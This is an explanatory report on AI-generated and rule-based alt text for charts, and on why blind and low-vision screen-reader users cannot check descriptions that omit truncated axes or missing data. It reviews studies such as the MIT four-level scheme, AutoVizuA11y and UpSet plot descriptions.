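# AI-generated alt text for charts and screen-reader users' inability to check it

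## How a chart reaches a screen-reader user, and what a description can leave out

Alt text (alternative text) is text that the maker of a web page or document attaches to an image. A screen reader, software that reads the content of a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display, presents the alt text in place of the image. One sentence is often enough for a photograph, but a chart contains many values and reflects a set of drawing decisions, such as where an axis starts, which years appear and what a line connects. A short text has to leave out most of them. For a long time, a person had to write the alt text, and often nobody did. Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and produce text, can now describe a chart in seconds, and blind or low-vision (BLV) people use them for this.

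A BLV reader often has only the description, so they can't check it against the chart as a sighted reader can, or tell when a detail is missing. This matters most for charts with a misleader, a design feature that leads readers to a wrong conclusion even though the plotted data are correct. One example is a truncated axis, a value axis that starts above zero and makes differences between bars look larger than they are. Another is a data gap, a period or category without data that the chart hides, for instance by running a line across it.

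### What a screen reader does with a chart

A screen reader reads a page's code one item at a time. A chart saved as an image file is a single item, and its alt text is all there is to read. Without alt text, the user hears a word like "graphic", or nothing. In *Understanding Screen-Reader Users' Experiences with Online Data Visualizations*, Sharif, Chintalapati and colleagues (2021) watched nine screen-reader users try 27 web pages that each contained a chart. On a third of the pages, the screen reader did not detect the chart, and the participants did not know it was there.

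The browser draws some charts from code instead of loading them as image files, and the developer can attach labels to the axes, bars and points. The screen reader reads these labels as a list, which can be hard to interpret. One of the nine participants heard "12k" and "1k" and could not tell whether these were axis labels or data.

A developer can also supply a data table. The user can move up, down, left or right through its cells and read exact values. In *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization*, Zong, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that reading a table line by line is tedious and hides the overall trend. They propose a navigable structure, usually a tree. The top item identifies and summarizes the chart, and the next level has a branch for each axis and one for the legend. Each axis branch divides into the intervals between tick marks, and the individual data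 values are at the bottom. They developed 15 prototypes over six months with a blind co-author, Daniel Hajas, and tried some of them with 13 blind and low-vision readers.

The tree can help readers notice misleading chart features. A reader who opens the branch for the vertical axis and goes to its lowest interval hears where the axis starts, even if nobody thought this worth mentioning. Alt text gives readers no way to look this up and, as Zong and colleagues put it, obliges blind readers to accept the author's interpretation of the data. But in 2022 trees were still rare in practice. Guidelines recommended alt text and tables, and developers mostly used those.

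### Access without AI

Sharif and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 screen-reader users and 36 people who do not use a screen reader. Each participant got three charts, one from each of three popular charting libraries, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each chart. One question asked for the highest or lowest value, another for a comparison of two points, and the third for a single value, a trend or a correlation, depending on the type of chart. Screen-reader users answered 34% of the questions correctly and spent 84.6 seconds on average, compared with 87% and 27.2 seconds for the other group. Later papers usually repeat the relative differences, which are 61% lower accuracy and 211% more time.

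The averages combine very different results for the three libraries. Google Charts adds a data table that only screen readers pick up, and with it screen-reader users got 73% of the answers right, compared with 17% for D3 and 11% for ChartJS. The other group did about equally well with all three. Using the table took almost two minutes per chart. The 34% average therefore depends largely on how developers had built the charts, and a different mix of libraries would have changed it considerably.

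The experiment's design, regardless of its size, limits what it can show about misleading charts. Sharif and colleagues scored both wrong answers and the option "unable to extract information" as inaccurate, so the result does not separate people who learned nothing from people who came away with something false. They also asked no questions about the drawing itself, such as where an axis began or whether a year lacked data.

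For *The Accessibility of Data Visualizations on the Web for Screen Reader Users*, Fan, Siu and colleagues (2023) audited 87 visualizations, surveyed 127 screen-reader users and observed 12 of them. Of the visualizations, 76 came from prominent search results for COVID-19 data. Three accessibility specialists checked these and found that, among the charts to which each criterion applied, 41% had an accessible table, 28% had an adequate summary and 5% made the trend available to a screen reader. The other 11 came from sites designed for accessibility from the start, and every chart there that had a trend made it available to a screen reader.

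When a site offered more than one form of the data, some of the 12 observed users checked one form against another. Several used alt text to confirm what they had heard in a sonification (data presented as sound, such as higher pitch for higher values), and others went to the table to clarify a trend that the alt text had summarized. Users also looked up the axis range in the alt text to attach numbers to the sounds. Four of the 12 were less confident in descriptions than in forms they could interpret for themselves, and one explained that "somebody had to decide which data points were worth mentioning". In the survey, 15 of the 85 people who said what they enjoyed about data-driven information named access to raw data, which let them verify claims and draw their own conclusions.

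Comparing two accounts of a chart can reveal a conflict but not settle it. On one site, the sonification changed daily while the alt text was out of date, so the two disagreed. A participant who noticed could not tell whether the site was wrong or whether they had misheard the sound. A sighted reader could check the chart itself.

### Who or what writes the description

The wariness that Fan and colleagues recorded in 2020 was about descriptions that people wrote or simple templates produced. When a language model writes the description instead, what it has to work from matters a great deal.

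A chart's author knows the data, which years are missing and why an axis starts where it does. But an author who truncated the axis, out of habit or on purpose, is unlikely to point it out. Authors also rarely find out how well their descriptions work for readers. *Understanding and Reducing the Challenges Faced by Creators of Accessible Online Data Visualizations* (Sharif, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 57 people who make visualizations. Of the 27 who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about accessibility, 24 rated it important, but only one reported testing charts with screen-reader users at all often.

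A model may instead have the data or the chart specification, which is machine-readable code (a Vega-Lite file, for example) that defines a chart's data, axes and encodings, which are rules such as "the height of the bar shows the number of sales". The model can then read the values, and usually the axis settings, as text, so it doesn't need to estimate them. Missing years appear as empty entries or as a jump in the dates, though the model still has to notice a jump. Its description may also omit facts that it has available. If asked for a one-sentence summary, it will probably leave out the axis.

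The remaining case is a model that has only the pixels, as any assistant does when it receives a screenshot. Unless the chart has printed values, the model must estimate heights against the tick labels. It can in principle read the lowest label and report that the axis starts there, but models often misread misleading charts. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on such charts and found that they averaged no better than guessing. Some facts do not appear in the image at all, so a model cannot recover them however well it reads charts.

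The listener may not know which of these cases applies, because ordinary alt text doesn't indicate who or what wrote it, or what it was based on.

### Two bars and an axis that starts at 15,000

A bar chart might show home sales of 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016, a rise of 5.1%. With an axis starting at zero, the bars would look almost equally tall. If the axis starts at 15,000 instead, the visible parts of the bars represent 509 and 1,303 sales, so the second bar is about 2.56 times as tall as the first. Edward Tufte's "lie factor" is the size of a change as drawn divided by its size in the data. Here the drawn increase is 156% and the real one is 5.1%, so the lie factor is about 30.

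Suppose a BLV reader gets the description "Home sales rose noticeably from 2015 to 2016." This is true, but the reader can infer almost nothing from it beyond the direction of the change, because "noticeably" could describe a rise of 5% or 156%. The reader also cannot tell whether the describer based the word on the numbers or on the heights of the bars. If it was based on the bars, the description repeats the chart's exaggeration and omits the axis that would have exposed it.

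"Home sales were 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016" is a much better sentence. The reader can work out that sales rose by 794, or 5.1%, and will get a more accurate idea of the market than many sighted people who glance at the bars. But the reader can't infer anything about the bars, because the same sentence fits a chart whose axis starts at zero, a chart whose axis starts at 15,000, and a plain table.

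If the description adds "The vertical axis starts at 15,000", the reader can subtract 15,000 from both values and divide to get the 2.6 ratio between the bars' heights. But the reader has to know that bar charts show values by length and that cutting off the bottom distorts the comparison. Without that knowledge, the sentence is just one more number. Fan and colleagues saw similar gaps in knowledge lead to errors with sonification, when participants new to it compared pitches across different plots and drew false conclusions. A description meant to warn readers would therefore do better to add the consequence, for instance "so the 2016 bar looks more than twice as tall, although sales rose by about 5%".

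A scheme from MIT sorts statements about charts into four levels. The lowest level covers facts about how a chart is built, such as where an axis starts. A writer short of space cuts dull facts like these first.

Exact values largely correct the false impression a truncated axis gives, because the fault is in the drawing. The axis makes the ratio between two numbers look wrong, but anyone who has both numbers can work out the right ratio. Tonglet and colleagues found something similar for models. When they had a model extract the data table and then answer questions from the table alone, accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. They attribute the gain to misleading features, including truncated axes, that do not carry over into a table.

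Including the values in a description helps only if they are right and the listener can remember them. A model that estimates values from pixels may get them wrong, and remembering them is easy with two bars but hopeless with 30. A sentence like "Sales jumped sharply, from 15,509 to 16,303" gives the values but exaggerates the change, and the listener has to do the division to find that sales rose by only about 5%.

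### A line across three missing years

In an invented example, a town library counts its visitors every year and publishes a line chart for 2016 to 2022. The counts are 52,000 in 2016, 54,000 in 2017, 62,000 in 2021 and 63,000 in 2022. There are no counts for 2018 to 2020 because the counter was broken. The charting software joins the 2017 and 2021 points with a straight line. Visits may have followed that line, but they could equally have collapsed and recovered.

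"Visits rose steadily from 52,000 in 2016 to 63,000 in 2022" gives two exact, correct values but omits that some years have no count, so the reader has every reason to believe it is based on seven annual counts. Exact values helped with the truncated axis, but they don't help here, because correct values for some years don't show that others are missing.

Listing all the values with their years would help a little, because an attentive listener might notice the jump from 2017 to 2021. But descriptions often leave things out, so the listener would still have to guess whether the library had no figures for the years between or the describer skipped them for brevity. Only a sentence that names the missing years, such as "There are no figures for 2018, 2019 and 2020," would settle this.

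Asking for more detail from a model that works from pixels can make the description worse. If the chart has no dots to mark the measured years, a line across a gap looks exactly like a line through real measurements. A reader who asks for the figure in each year may then get 56,000 for 2018, 58,000 for 2019 and 60,000 for 2020. The model has read these values accurately off the line, but they were never counted. Asking for exact values was right for the home-sales chart, but here it produces three invented data points that sound as reliable as the rest. The author, or a model with the library's own data file, could avoid this, while a model with only the image may have no way to.

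### Wrong about the data, or unaware of the drawing

The two charts can cause two kinds of harm to someone who depends on a description. The reader may get a wrong idea of the data, believing that home sales more than doubled or that library visits rose every year. The reader may also never learn that somebody drew the chart in a misleading way. A description can prevent one harm without preventing the other. For example, the sentence with the two sales figures gives the reader a correct idea of the market but doesn't reveal that the chart is misleading.

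A description that gets the data right is often enough, but people also use charts to judge whoever published them. A reader who is never told about the axis can't hold it against the publisher or be more careful with the publisher's next chart. The axis also matters when people talk about charts. If a colleague says that sales "shot up", a reader who has only the two values will be baffled, while one who knows about the axis can explain the colleague's mistake. A participant blind since birth told Sharif and colleagues something similar about the COVID-19 curves, though he was talking about ordinary charts. He said that to take part in a conversation, "you should know what the visual aspect means".

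For the library chart, the statement "There are no figures for 2018 to 2020" corrects the reader's wrong idea of the data. But unless the description also says that the line continues across those years as if there were figures, the reader won't know the chart is drawn that way.

Misleading charts also fool sighted readers. On two tests that Tonglet and colleagues cite, human accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower on misleading charts than on sound ones. People who can see the axis still overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. But a sighted reader who begins to doubt a chart, or whose friend suggests looking at where the axis starts, can check it at any time without help. A BLV reader who has only a description can learn where the axis starts only if the description includes it. If it doesn't, rereading won't help, and the reader has to ask a sighted person or ask a model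 and take its word. When there is no reasonable alternative to the model, the researchers Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield call this compelled reliance.

Readers also need to know what to ask. A careful reader can ask where the axis starts on any bar chart, and the answer is printed on most of them. It is less obvious to ask whether any years are missing from a line chart if the reader has only heard the line described as rising steadily.

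## The MIT study of what blind readers want a chart description to say

Anyone who writes a chart description, or instructs a model to write one, has to decide which facts to include. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2022), MIT researchers Lundgard and Satyanarayan classified the statements people make about charts, then had 30 blind and 90 sighted readers rank the categories by usefulness. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) still gives their results as advice, including both the classification and the finding that readers have little use for background information.

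### Four levels from 2,147 sentences

Lundgard and Satyanarayan meant to start from published descriptions, but the news sites they searched, including FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times, usually had none. Instead, they collected 330 descriptions from more than 100 students in a graduate visualization class and wrote their own for 20 charts, as fully as they could. They sorted the sentences by content, changing or adding a category whenever a sentence didn't fit.

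To test the categories, they recruited 120 people online and had each describe five charts, drawn at random from a set of 50 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. This gave 582 descriptions with 2,147 sentences. Two researchers labeled every sentence independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, which resulted in the four-level model. The examples below reword sentences that participants wrote, or received as a prompt, for one bar chart of COVID-19 mortality by age.

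| Level | What a statement covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, construction | Chart type, title, axis labels and ranges, legend, colors | The vertical axis shows the mortality rate from 0 to 15%. |
| L2, statistics | Highest and lowest values, averages, outliers, correlations, comparisons of points | The rate is highest among people aged 80 and over. |
| L3, perceived patterns | Trends, clusters and exceptions, usually in everyday language | The rate rises with age, especially from the forties onward. |
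| L4, outside context | Explanations, events and expert knowledge that the chart does not contain | Immunity declines with age, and other illnesses become more common. |

The levels also differ in what the describer needs. The chart specification or the image is enough for L1, but L2 requires the data. For L3, a person, or possibly a program, has to look at the drawn chart and judge which shapes matter. L4 requires knowledge from outside the chart, and in 2021 the researchers thought only people could supply it, except in a few narrow domains. That has since changed. *Semantic Scaffolding* (2025) lists automatic L4 context as an advantage of language models, and *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) uses the four levels to examine what models add.

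In the corpus, 9.1% of the sentences were L1, 35.1% L2, 42.9% L3 and 12.9% L4. These shares don't show what people would write unprompted, because the survey supplied ready-made L1 sentences and asked for something beyond them. It did this because some participants in the pilot had done little more than repeat the title and axis labels. We therefore can't use the corpus to estimate how often a writer would think to mention where an axis starts.

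### Where an axis range and a data gap fit

The range of an axis belongs to L1. Lundgard and Satyanarayan give a sentence template with slots for the minimum and maximum of each axis, and a program that fills it from the chart specification will always include them. But a text can contain only L1 content and still omit the range. Their *Corpus Summary and Evaluation Materials* reproduces the texts that readers later ranked. For two of the five bar charts, the L1 text names what the value axis measures but not where it starts or ends.

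For the home-sales chart, the template would produce "from 15,000" but would not add that the bars exaggerate the increase. The scheme has no obvious place for that second statement, which compares the drawing with the data, though L3 probably comes closest. *VisText* (2023), a paper introducing a dataset of chart captions, sorted a sample of captions by level and set aside remarks such as "this chart is hard to read" as not categorizable. A warning that a chart misleads might have been set aside too.

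A data gap is harder to assign to a level. In the library example, an L1 sentence would correctly give the range of the horizontal axis as 2016 to 2022, and L2 sentences would report statistics about the counts that exist. "There are no figures for 2018 to 2020" describes the dataset and falls somewhere between the two levels. A writer who goes through the levels in order never reaches a step for checking whether data is missing.

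### How blind and sighted readers ranked the levels

For the ranking study, Lundgard and Satyanarayan chose 15 charts and put together four texts for each, one per level, mostly from sentences that survey participants had written. Readers got the four texts unlabeled and in random order, along with a fifth about a different chart to catch people who weren't reading. The researchers described a context, such as a newspaper article on COVID-19 testing, and asked which content would be most useful to include in a description. Readers then ranked each text from 1 (least useful) to 4 (most useful). The researchers deliberately left "useful" undefined.

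Sighted readers saw the chart, while blind readers were told only that it was inaccessible and that the raw data were unavailable. Each blind reader ranked the texts for all 15 charts, and each sighted reader ranked them for five, which gave 1,800 rankings per group.

Blind readers ranked L2 and L3 as most useful and L1 and L4 as least useful, with no statistically significant difference within either pair. Sighted readers found texts more useful the higher their level, though the difference between L3 and L4 just missed significance. The groups disagreed most about L4, which sighted readers liked best. They may have disagreed partly because sighted readers had the chart on the screen, so they had little use for a text that repeated its labels and values and more use for outside context, which the chart can't provide.

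Readers in both groups disagreed about L1. Most ranked it last, but blind readers put it first in 101 of 450 rankings. Their comments help explain this. One called descriptions that gave only axes and colors "almost useless", while another thought the same content would make a great description if combined with L2 or L3. Twelve of the 30 blind readers said the most useful descriptions combine levels.

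The blind readers were an unrepresentative sample of screen-reader users. The researchers found them through friends in the blind community and on Twitter, most had a bachelor's degree, and on average they rated their understanding of visualization concepts at 6.3 out of 7. People less familiar with charts might want more explanation. *Customization is Key* (2023), a later study of adjustable descriptions, also found that preferences vary widely between users. It argues for customization because preferences may also change with the task.

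### Why blind readers rejected outside context

Nineteen of the 30 blind readers said emphatically that a description should not contain the writer's interpretation or outside context. One wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Another wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone's analysis. Among the 90 sighted readers, 37 said the opposite, often that a good description tells a story, and only four wanted this material kept out. In MIT News' *Making data visualizations more accessible*, Lundgard connects the blind readers' answers with agency and control, saying they did not want a description to tell them what to think about the data.

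Readers had good reason to turn down the L4 texts they had just read. In one, the writer speculated that rural areas have more teenage pregnancies because of a "lack of education or entertainment" and called the rate "shockingly high". In another, the writer suggested that overdoses in West Virginia might be rising because people were becoming more stressed. These were guesses by survey participants with no particular knowledge of the subject. Readers who turned them down might still welcome sourced context. In *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025), one reader liked some L4 content because it backed up claims with specific examples.

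### A description that follows the preferences

A writer who followed the rankings literally would use only L2 and L3. For the library chart, "Visits rose steadily from 52,000 in 2016 to 63,000 in 2022" fits the rankings exactly because it consists of two values and a trend, but it hides the three missing years. For home sales, the two figures and the word "rose" would satisfy the same preferences without mentioning the axis.

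These examples are constructed, but the study's materials contain a real one. A line chart shows the share prices of five technology companies from 2000 to 2010. The L2 text says that Google's price has risen steeply since mid-2004 and has been the highest since then. The L3 text says that Google's shares "surged up" in mid-2004 and permanently overtook the other four. A reader of both is likely to conclude that Google's shares were cheaper before 2004. In fact, they had no market price until trading began in August 2004.

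Adding the L1 text doesn't help, because it lists Google among the five companies and gives the years as 2000 to 2010. Only the L4 text says there was no Google price from 2000 to 2004. It gives the wrong reason (the company had existed since 1998) and then speculates about YouTube and the iPhone. An editor who cut the L4 text because blind readers dislike speculation would also cut the only mention of the missing prices.

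For a scatter plot of COVID-19 tests and confirmed cases, the L3 text says that the countries with the fewest tests and cases appear to be in Africa. The L4 text adds that the true number of cases there may be unknown because testing was limited. Without that sentence, a reader might take the low counts to mean that few people were infected. Only the L1 text mentions the logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios.

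So a description can follow the stated preferences and still omit a fact without which the rest is misleading. This isn't the readers' fault, because they objected to opinions, and "there is no Google price before 2004" is not an opinion. It appeared in the L4 text because the writer tried to explain the gap from memory, but someone looking at the chart could have reported, without any outside knowledge, that the line starts late. It would be a mistake to remove all L4 content because readers dislike commentary.

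### What the rankings cannot show

Readers ranked the four texts against one another, so a reader who put L1 last judged it the worst one to get on its own. That reader might still want one L1 sentence in every description. The study did not measure how much a sentence about the axis adds to a text that already gives the values and the trend.

The charts also gave readers little reason to value L1. Among the bar and line charts, seven L1 texts give the range of the value axis, and in all seven it starts at zero, as readers would expect. If one axis had started at 15,000 and readers had known that this exaggerates the differences between bars, they might have ranked axis information differently.

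Most importantly, the researchers did not test what the readers understood. Their questionnaire covered how often readers met inaccessible charts and what makes a description useful, but not what a chart had shown or whether a text had left anything out. Some of the texts contain errors. For a chart of US interest rates, the rate levels off at around 5% in the L2 text and at 6% in the L3 text. The L3 text on technology shares dates Amazon's highest price to the end of 2019, but the chart ends in 2010. The rankings don't show whether any readers noticed these errors. A reader can find a false text useful because it is clear and specific. Omissions are even harder to take into account, because readers would have to know about the missing fact to mark the description down for it.

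### What people missed in interviews

Jung, Mehta and colleagues came a little closer to addressing this question in *Communicating Visualizations without Visuals*. They interviewed 22 screen-reader users, 21 blind and one with low vision, about four news charts. Each participant got a different style of alt text for each chart: a brief description, a detailed description with axes and colors, a summary of the trends, or the data points. After each chart, the researchers read out a full description and asked how the participant would improve the alt text.

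Participants often noticed when a brief description left out the axes. "I didn't hear the X and Y-axis," said one, who found the chart harder to follow without them. Another valued the range because it set the boundaries of what the chart showed. People who learned at school that bar charts have axes can notice when a description omits them, which could help them detect a truncated axis. But these participants wanted the axes to help them imagine the chart, and nothing in the interviews shows that a range starting above zero would have made them suspicious.

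No participant noticed the absence of tick information, meaning the intervals marked along an axis. Jung and colleagues conclude that descriptions may not need it. But participants may also have missed the omission because they didn't expect that information. Ticks are usually dull, but if the labels under the library chart jumped from 2017 to 2021, they would be the only sign in the picture that years were missing.

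All 22 participants wanted the underlying data, partly to check what others had said about it. One had read that a trend was rising gradually overall, then went through the table and found stretches where it flattened out. Another didn't object to a summary of the trends but "would want to see it for myself anyway". Jung and colleagues recommend a data table next to the chart, along with the chart type, the axes and their ranges, and the trend.

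The study's vaccination chart shows why a table is useful. The trend text mentions "a few zero days and some spikes". The table lists 0 doses on December 24 and 25, 2020, and 936,560 on December 26. Since the chart counted doses on the day they were reported, the zeros probably mean that no reports came in over Christmas. Readers can work that out from the dates in the table, but if they have only the trend text, they may think that vaccination stopped.

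The participants also wanted a neutral tone, and one heard an opinion even in the word "only". So Jung and colleagues advise writers to avoid phrases like "very large gap" and to describe trends using the data instead of colors and shapes. This advice protects readers from descriptions that repeat a chart's exaggeration. It also discourages writers from saying how the chart looks, although several participants wanted to know what a sighted person would see.

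### What authors write in practice

In *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications*, Chintalapati, Bragg and Wang (2022) searched about 25,000 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) and accessibility, and sorted the alt text of 547 charts by the four levels. Most of the texts had some L1 content. Half mentioned extremes or outliers, but only 31% mentioned major trends or comparisons, one of the two kinds of content that blind readers had ranked highest. The shares with L2 and L3 content did not change significantly between 2010 and 2020.

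The alt text in the sample is probably better than what authors in general write. It comes from fields whose main conferences ask for alt text, and the researchers discarded anything shorter than 80 characters. When they first looked at 5,000 papers from all fields, they found only one descriptive alt text.

Naming the chart type is enough to count as L1, so it can still be true that writers drop other construction details as dull, despite the high share of L1 content. In their own sample of 752 chart descriptions from CHI, a large HCI conference, Jung and colleagues found that 48% only summarized the topic and another 12% added only the chart type. At least 60% therefore did not mention the axes, let alone where they started.

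## Alt text generated when a chart is published: AutoVizuA11y and the UpSet descriptions

Since authors rarely mention the axes, a publisher could instead have software write the alt text from the chart's data and settings. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists misread axis ranges, invented labels and confident claims about nonexistent trends as common failures of AI figure descriptions. The guide's own alt text comes from each plot's data and code. But access to the axis settings only helps if the software uses them, and the best-documented tool of this kind deliberately leaves them out.

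### What AutoVizuA11y gives the model

*AutoVizuA11y* (Duarte, Costa and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool from the Portuguese software company Feedzai. A web developer wraps a chart in the tool and supplies the data, a title, the chart type and a few words of context, such as "nutrition website". The tool calculates the average and sends it to an OpenAI language model with the context, the title and the data. It prompts the model to describe the trends, "starting with the conclusion", and then prompts it again to summarize that description in fewer than 60 words. By default, the screen reader announces the title, the chart type, the words "Automatic description" and the short version. Users can hear the long version by pressing a keyboard shortcut.

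Earlier versions of the prompt also contained the axes, the chart's orientation, and the highest and lowest values. Duarte and colleagues removed the axes and orientation, which added nothing to a summary of the data. They had already dropped descriptions of the chart's appearance, which the screen-reader users they consulted considered secondary. The model could find the highest and lowest values by itself, but it got averages wrong, so the tool calculates the averages.

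For the home-sales chart, the model would receive the two sales figures but not the bars or the axis's starting point of 15,000, so its description could neither repeat the exaggeration nor warn readers about the axis. For the library chart, it would receive four counts with their years and might detect the gap between 2017 and 2021. It might still leave the gap out, because it is prompted to describe trends. If the long description omits the gap, the short one will too, because the model writes the short one from the long one alone.

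Shortening can also make a correct description misleading. In the paper's example, a chart of the ten most populous countries, the long description gives 1,425.89 million people for China, 1,417.17 million for India and 338.29 million for the United States. The short one gives only the combined figure for China and India, 2,843.06 million, and describes the United States' population as "less than a quarter of China and India's". The US population is just under a quarter of either country's alone, but about an eighth of the combined figure the listener has just heard. Someone who takes a quarter of that figure will put the US population at about 700 million.

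### What the reader can look up

The reader can clear up this confusion without trusting the model. Arrow keys move from the chart to its individual values, each with a label such as "Bananas: 105 calories". Other keys give the minimum, average and maximum, how far the current value is from each, and the current value's rank. The tool calculates all of this from the data.

A reader who steps through the library chart would hear 2017 followed by 2021 and could work out that years are missing. The shortcut for the average would give 57,750, the mean of the four years with counts, with no mention of the three missing years. On the home-sales chart, the reader could get both values, but none of the shortcuts in the paper gives the value where the axis starts. The reader can therefore check the model's description of the data but can't find out how the chart is drawn.

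Duarte and colleagues tested AutoVizuA11y with 15 screen-reader users, 13 of them blind and two with low vision. Each participant used a dashboard of ten charts for a fictional bank account to do eight tasks, such as counting the values, finding the lowest one or comparing one with the average. They got 107 of 120 answers right (89%) and took 66 seconds per task on average. They gave the tool 83.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

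Participants chose how to find each answer. They were fastest when they relied on a description, at 43 seconds, but were right only 32 times out of 38. Using the shortcuts took them 80 seconds, and they were right 27 times out of 28. The methods can't be compared fairly, because people may have used them for different tasks. Still, false descriptions don't seem to have caused the wrong answers. The model wrote the descriptions during the sessions, and the moderator, who could hear the screen reader, noticed no errors. But a moderator listening for false statements could easily miss an omission, and the tasks Duarte and colleagues describe don't ask about axes or missing data.

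The paper concludes that charts with these features don't need a separate table. Most participants agreed, but two said they would still rather explore data in a table.

### Fixed rules for one type of chart

*Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots*, by McNutt, McCracken and colleagues, by contrast uses no language model. An UpSet plot shows how groups, or sets, overlap. In one example, the four sets are the winners of each grand slam tennis tournament. Each combination of tournaments is an intersection, and a bar shows how many players have won exactly that combination. Biomedical researchers often use these plots, for instance to show which symptoms occur together.

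To find out what a description should cover, the researchers studied 80 plots from 41 published papers and turned the patterns they found into rules. For example, the program classifies the set sizes as "diverging a lot" if they vary by more than 30%, and as "roughly equal" if they vary by less than 10%. It also always reports any elements that belong to all the sets or to none. The program uses the data and a machine-readable summary of the plot to fill in a short and a long text template. The long text gives the number of sets, the sorting order, the largest intersections, some statistics and the trends.

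Of the 80 plots, 18 did not show set sizes. The researchers warn that this can mislead viewers, because two large sets may share many elements even if they are only weakly related. Their program works from the data, so its description can give blind readers a comparison of set sizes that sighted readers can't get from the plot. But the paper describes no rule for telling readers that the plot omits the sizes.

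Rules also produce errors and awkward results. Some datasets had labels such as "ALL_X_citri_subsp_citri_UI6_NZ_CP008992", which a blind co-author found hard to follow with a screen reader, so the program now shortens them. The published definitions of "low-degree" intersections (two or three sets) and "high-degree" intersections (at least half of the sets) also overlap, so an intersection of three sets in the four-set tennis plot fits both. But a rule produces the same error every time, and because the code is public, anyone can find and correct it.

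### A correct text that readers misunderstood

McNutt and colleagues interviewed 11 BLV screen-reader users, who read a short training page and then a description of a plot of COVID-19 symptoms. They found the description informative and about the right length, and liked the headings. But four could not identify the largest intersection, fatigue with loss of smell, even though the template names it. One thought an intersection might be "a person and a symptom together". The researchers later added a glossary and bullet points.

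Two participants had enough sight to look at the plot afterwards with magnification. Both said it didn't match what they had imagined. "I wasn't expecting the bubbles," said one, who had pictured a bar chart. The other nine couldn't make this comparison. Seven of the 11 participants said they would prefer a tactile display.

The researchers also gave text, plots or both to 83 sighted people. Participants answered about as many questions correctly from the text as from the plot, but took about 40 seconds longer with the text. With the tennis data they did better from the text (87.5% against 79.2%), probably because some confused set sizes with intersection sizes in the plot.

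For comparison, McNutt and colleagues had GPT and Claude models describe UpSet plots in late summer 2024. They varied the prompt's contents, such as the image, the data, an example description and an explanation of the patterns. The models sometimes wrote very good descriptions, which often read more like a story than the template-generated text did. But quality varied between attempts, even with the randomness setting at zero, and some descriptions contained false statements. The models also did better on familiar subjects such as movies than on data unlike anything in their training. The researchers leave open whether the better prose justifies the risk of errors.

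### Rules or a model

A publisher could handle both of this report's example charts with two rules. If a bar chart's value axis doesn't start at zero, the alt text says where it starts and that the bars exaggerate the differences. If a chart shows yearly data and some years have no value, the alt text lists those years. These sentences would appear whenever a rule applied, whether or not anyone thought them interesting.

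Whoever writes the rules has to foresee each case. A rule that flags missing dates would flag every weekend in a chart of share prices, because stock exchanges are closed then. A line chart can reasonably start above zero, so the axis rule has to account for the chart type. A bar chart with a piece cut out of the middle of its axis needs another rule, and a new type of chart needs a new set of rules, as UpSet plots did. A language model can attempt all of these cases at once, but what it mentions can vary each time.

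Vannini, Locher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated German Alt Text Generation for News Charts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write ten descriptions of each of 27 bar and line charts from the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper. They gave it the charts, the data, detailed instructions and sample descriptions. The part with the chart type, axis labels and value ranges hardly changed between runs, while the overview and long description varied considerably more, especially for complex charts. The researchers therefore suggest using a template for the first part and a model for the rest.

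Like the MIT template, this one would give the range of a truncated axis but not explain how the truncation changes the look of the bars. The model is unlikely to add that explanation, because the instructions call for a neutral tone and allow only the German verbs for "rise" and "fall" in descriptions of a trend. These instructions should prevent "sales shot up", but nothing in them would prompt a warning that the chart makes sales appear to have shot up.

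The combination also requires the chart's data. If the publisher has only an old image, the rules can't be applied, and a model has to read the picture. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, by Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, tested ten OpenAI and Google models on 1,725 scatter plots in mid-2025. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the best models counted clusters correctly more than 90% of the time, but no model located more than a quarter of the clusters by the study's strict standard. When a plot had no clusters, some models reported clusters more than 99% of the time unless they had seen enough examples. A blind reader told that such a plot has three clusters would have no reason to suspect that there are none. Newer models may do better, and the study tested chart reading, not alt text.

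### Letting the reader choose

Someone on the publisher's side decides what the alt text covers, whether a rule or a model writes it. Sharif, Zhang and Wobbrock (2025) object in *Increasing Agency of Screen-Reader Users in Consuming Information From Online Data Visualizations* that screen-reader users get only the information the chart's creator chose for them. In their survey of 60 screen-reader users, 75% wanted to customize alt text. Some wanted more than the usual average, maximum and minimum, while others were tired of long descriptions.

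VoxEx is a browser extension and website where users set their preferences once. They can choose how detailed descriptions should be, how tables are sorted, and whether to hear the title, the chart type or statistics such as the standard deviation. The extension passes these settings to each web page, and the page's developer writes code that adds or removes information to match, so one user might hear only the average while another hears every statistic.

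The three screen-reader users who tried VoxEx over five days liked the control it gave them, and one said it saved time. Three chart creators rated it very easy to support, though they had only seen a demonstration. Sharif and colleagues did not measure whether VoxEx helped anyone understand charts better.

VoxEx only partly answers the objection, because users choose from a list someone else wrote, and a setting has no effect unless the page's developer supports it. The options in the paper don't include where an axis starts or whether data is missing. Even if they did, users would have to know that these matter before turning them on. Participants hadn't clearly asked for information about uncertainty in the data, for example, and the researchers added that setting because earlier research had found it important.

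Customization also lets readers turn off information they need. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a creator may consider uncertainty essential even if the user prefers not to hear it, and they leave the question of how to balance the two to future work. One solution would be to let readers shorten everything except warnings, so that someone who asks only for the average would still hear that three years of data are missing.

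### What the web standard requires

The main standard for accessible websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It requires images to have a text alternative that serves an equivalent purpose. Vannini and colleagues note that the European Accessibility Act has also required digital media providers in the EU to offer text alternatives for charts since June 2025. According to figures they cite from WebAIM, an accessibility organization, 55.5% of the million most-visited pages still lacked alt text for images in 2025.

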